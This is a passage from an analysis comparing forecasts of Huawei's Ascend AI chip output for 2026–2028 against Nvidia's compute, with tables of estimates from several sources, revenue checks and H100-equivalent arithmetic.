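| Rubin, 288 GB | 17.5 PFLOPS | 8.8× | 96× |
| Four-die Rubin Ultra, 1 TB | 35 PFLOPS | 4.9× | 54× |

Huawei would come closest to Nvidia in total compute if Nvidia built the chip with the best specifications, because each one uses so much HBM. Nvidia reportedly dropped that design. The figures in the top two rows also depend on TSMC supplying enough logic dies, so the true figure for a 192 GB chip could be lower than 157.

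### How other forecasts compare

Most published forecasts for 2026 put Huawei's output between one and two million chips. They are hard to compare because some count dies rather than chips and others cover only one model.

| Source | Date | Forecast for 2026 | Later forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 250,000–300,000 910Cs on Chinese HBM alone | – |
| Gulf News | September 2025 | 600,000 910Cs; up to 1.6 million dies in all | – |
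| McGuire, median | December 2025 | 1 million chips | 2 million in 2027 |
| McGuire, high | December 2025 | 2 million chips | 4 million in 2027 |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | 1.5 million chips | about 980,000 in 2028, on Chinese HBM alone |

Huawei's plan for 1.6 million dies, reported by Gulf News, would yield at most 800,000 chips, because both the 910C and the 950 have two logic dies. Huawei has evidently raised its target since then. Epoch AI cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends this year, about twice as many.

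Patel and colleagues predicted that, without smuggling, China would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025. For chips with HBM, they may be right even with some smuggling. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes 750,000 chips with HBM, slightly fewer than the 800,000 Ascends made in 2025. All the growth comes from the 950PR, which uses slower memory, and Patel and colleagues had dismissed such memory as unsuitable for leading language models.

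In McGuire's median case, Huawei's total compute is under 3% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1% in 2027. In the high case, it falls from 4% to 2%. The median for 2027 fits the HBM estimates above if about 700,000 of the two million chips are 950PRs. The high case fits only if Huawei makes mostly 950PRs, because four million 950DTs would need three times the available HBM. McGuire assumed Nvidia would make 10 million chips in 2027, a fifth of them the four-die Rubin Ultra. Replacing those with the two-die version raises Huawei's share only slightly, to 1.1% in the median case and 2.3% in the high case.

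DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts 2.12 million high-end accelerators from all Chinese companies in 2026, with Huawei taking more than half of the domestic market. That suggests at least a million Ascends. It also puts Chinese companies' share of the world market at about 13% by units, which is a poor guide to their share of compute.

Huawei's expected revenue fits the lower forecasts better. Tom's Hardware reports that the company expects $12 billion from AI chips this year, which works out to $8,000 per chip if it sells 1.5 million. Even at $20,000 each, 320,000 950DTs would bring in more than half of the $12 billion, leaving an average of less than $5,000 for each of the other chips. The 1.5 million figure therefore looks high, unless Huawei set its revenue forecast before it raised prices or doesn't count chips for its own cloud as sales.

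Bernstein, an investment research firm, seems far more optimistic about China. It expects Huawei to have half of the Chinese AI chip market in 2026 and Nvidia 8%, according to TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025). Forkast reports that Bernstein also expects Chinese production to exceed domestic demand by 2028. Aigazine, a small AI news site, puts production at $91 billion and demand at $88 billion.

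These forecasts are in dollars, and Chinese compute is expensive. At the 950DT's current price, one H100-equivalent costs about $74,000, so

$91 billion ÷ $74,000 ≈ 1.2 million H100-equivalents

from all Chinese companies together. That is close to what Epoch AI expects from Huawei alone, and about 1% of Nvidia's output in 2028. If prices halve by then, the same revenue would buy about 2.5 million. China could meet all the demand that its customers can afford at those prices and still produce a few percent of Nvidia's compute.
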